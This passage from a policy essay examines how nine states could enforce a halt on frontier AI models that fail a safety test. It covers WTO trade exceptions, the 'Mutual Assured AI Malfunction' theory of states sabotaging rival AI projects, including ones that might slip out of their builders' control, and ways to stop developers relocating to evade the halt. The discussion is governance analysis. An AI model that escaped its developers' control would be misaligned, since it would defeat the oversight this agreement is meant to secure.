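The security exception lets a government take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security, including in war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on the equivalent exception for goods in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade. It accepted Russia's defence but held that panels, not just the government concerned, can decide whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected the American defence of steel tariffs because the situation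 was not comparable in gravity to war. The United States insists that each government judges its own security. If the panels are right, one company's failed test in a friendly state probably would not qualify as an emergency, though a serious wave of cyberattacks might.

The general exceptions suit an AI ban better because they cover measures necessary to protect human life or public order and require no emergency. Antigua used the same agreement to challenge American laws against online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and order. But it found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies, since another law appeared to let those companies take remote bets on horse races. The nine states should therefore ban every model that fails the test, including those from their own developers.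 A ban on all AI from the host state would be much harder to justify.

A member that lost such a case could stall it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which still cannot hear appeals. Retaliation by the host state is probably a more serious constraint than a WTO ruling.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the leading states could restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would have strong reasons to disable the project first. Each state knows this, so none should expect to win by racing. The three compare this condition to nuclear deterrence and argue that the great powers are already in it.

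To make this arrangement safer, the proposal would also have states make clear how their responses could escalate, build data centres away from cities, and distinguish a project that threatens others from ordinary uses of AI.

The weakest point in the argument for deterrence by sabotage is that a rival has to see the dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that states could miss a secret project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), is more sympathetic but thinks the line that would justify sabotage is too unclear and may come too late. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after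 an attack, while sabotage would have to come before one, so a nervous government has a reason to act early.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines. That is true, but the nuclear powers came close to war by mistake more than once, even though they could count one another's missiles. A sabotaged project may also resume within months, possibly at a better-protected site.

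This kind of deterrence would not help the nine states much, whatever its merits between great powers. Most of them could not credibly threaten a superpower's data centres, and Developer A's model is dangerous even though it offers no prospect of world domination. Deterrence would also leave each state to judge its rivals alone, whereas the institute's own draft treaty at least puts the use of force under a council's review. An incident channel and shared evaluations would make a mistaken attack less likely, which is a reason to want them even if deterrence works.

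### When a developer moves

If Developer A's host state joins, the company could try to move to a state outside the agreement. It can change its registered office in weeks and copy its model's weights to another country within hours or days. Moving its staff and chips and securing a new power supply takes much longer. A developer may not have to move at all if it can use a foreign subsidiary, as The Metals Company did for seabed mining.

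Moving would not protect the company's sales. If all ten states barred it afterwards, it would lose $12 billion a year and earn only 40% of the failed model's $3 billion, or $1.2 billion. A new host would have to offer a great deal to make up the difference, though a rich government that wanted its own frontier developer might do so.

Research on other industries suggests that regulation alone seldom drives companies abroad. In a 2017 review of studies on environmental rules, Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that strict rules had small effects on where companies put their plants, compared with factors such as transport costs and the availability of workers. But halting a company's best product costs it more than most environmental rules do, so drafters should still prepare for companies to relocate.

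Governments have tried to keep applying their rules to companies that move abroad and to people who work for foreign companies. Under American tax law, a company that moves its parent abroad can still count as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent and it has little real business in the new country. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping to develop advanced chips at certain Chinese factories without a licence, even if they worked for foreign companies. After the AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to a sale to Meta, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese export and investment rules.

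An AI agreement could combine these approaches:

- The duties that outlast a developer's membership bind its whole corporate group and any company that buys the model.
- The developer needs a licence from its host state to send the weights of a frontier model abroad. The United States adopted such a rule for the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced its repeal in May, before companies had to comply.
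- The developer loses its deposit if it releases a halted model from its new home.
- Members bar the relocated company from their markets until it meets the condition.

The licence has to apply before the developer leaves, because its old host state cannot retrieve weights that are already on a foreign server. The deposit is useful for a similar reason, since its holder already has the money when the developer leaves. A court order against the company is less useful, because the new host state may refuse to enforce it.

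Members should be more restrained in imposing duties on individuals. A member could forbid its citizens to help release a model under a halt, but a general ban on working for foreign developers would punish researchers who had broken no promise and make it harder for companies in the coalition to recruit. The ban also would not cover foreign employees. If a few of them left Developer A and trained a similar model in an outsider state, without taking Developer A's weights or code, their new company would have no obligations to the members until it wanted to sell in a member state.

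The agreement should not treat every move by a developer as an attempt to avoid enforcement. A developer that moves to another member state for cheaper electricity remains under the same condition, and the two states only have to agree on the day the new host takes over supervision. If they leave a gap in supervision, the old host should remain responsible until the new host confirms in writing that it has an order ready to enforce.
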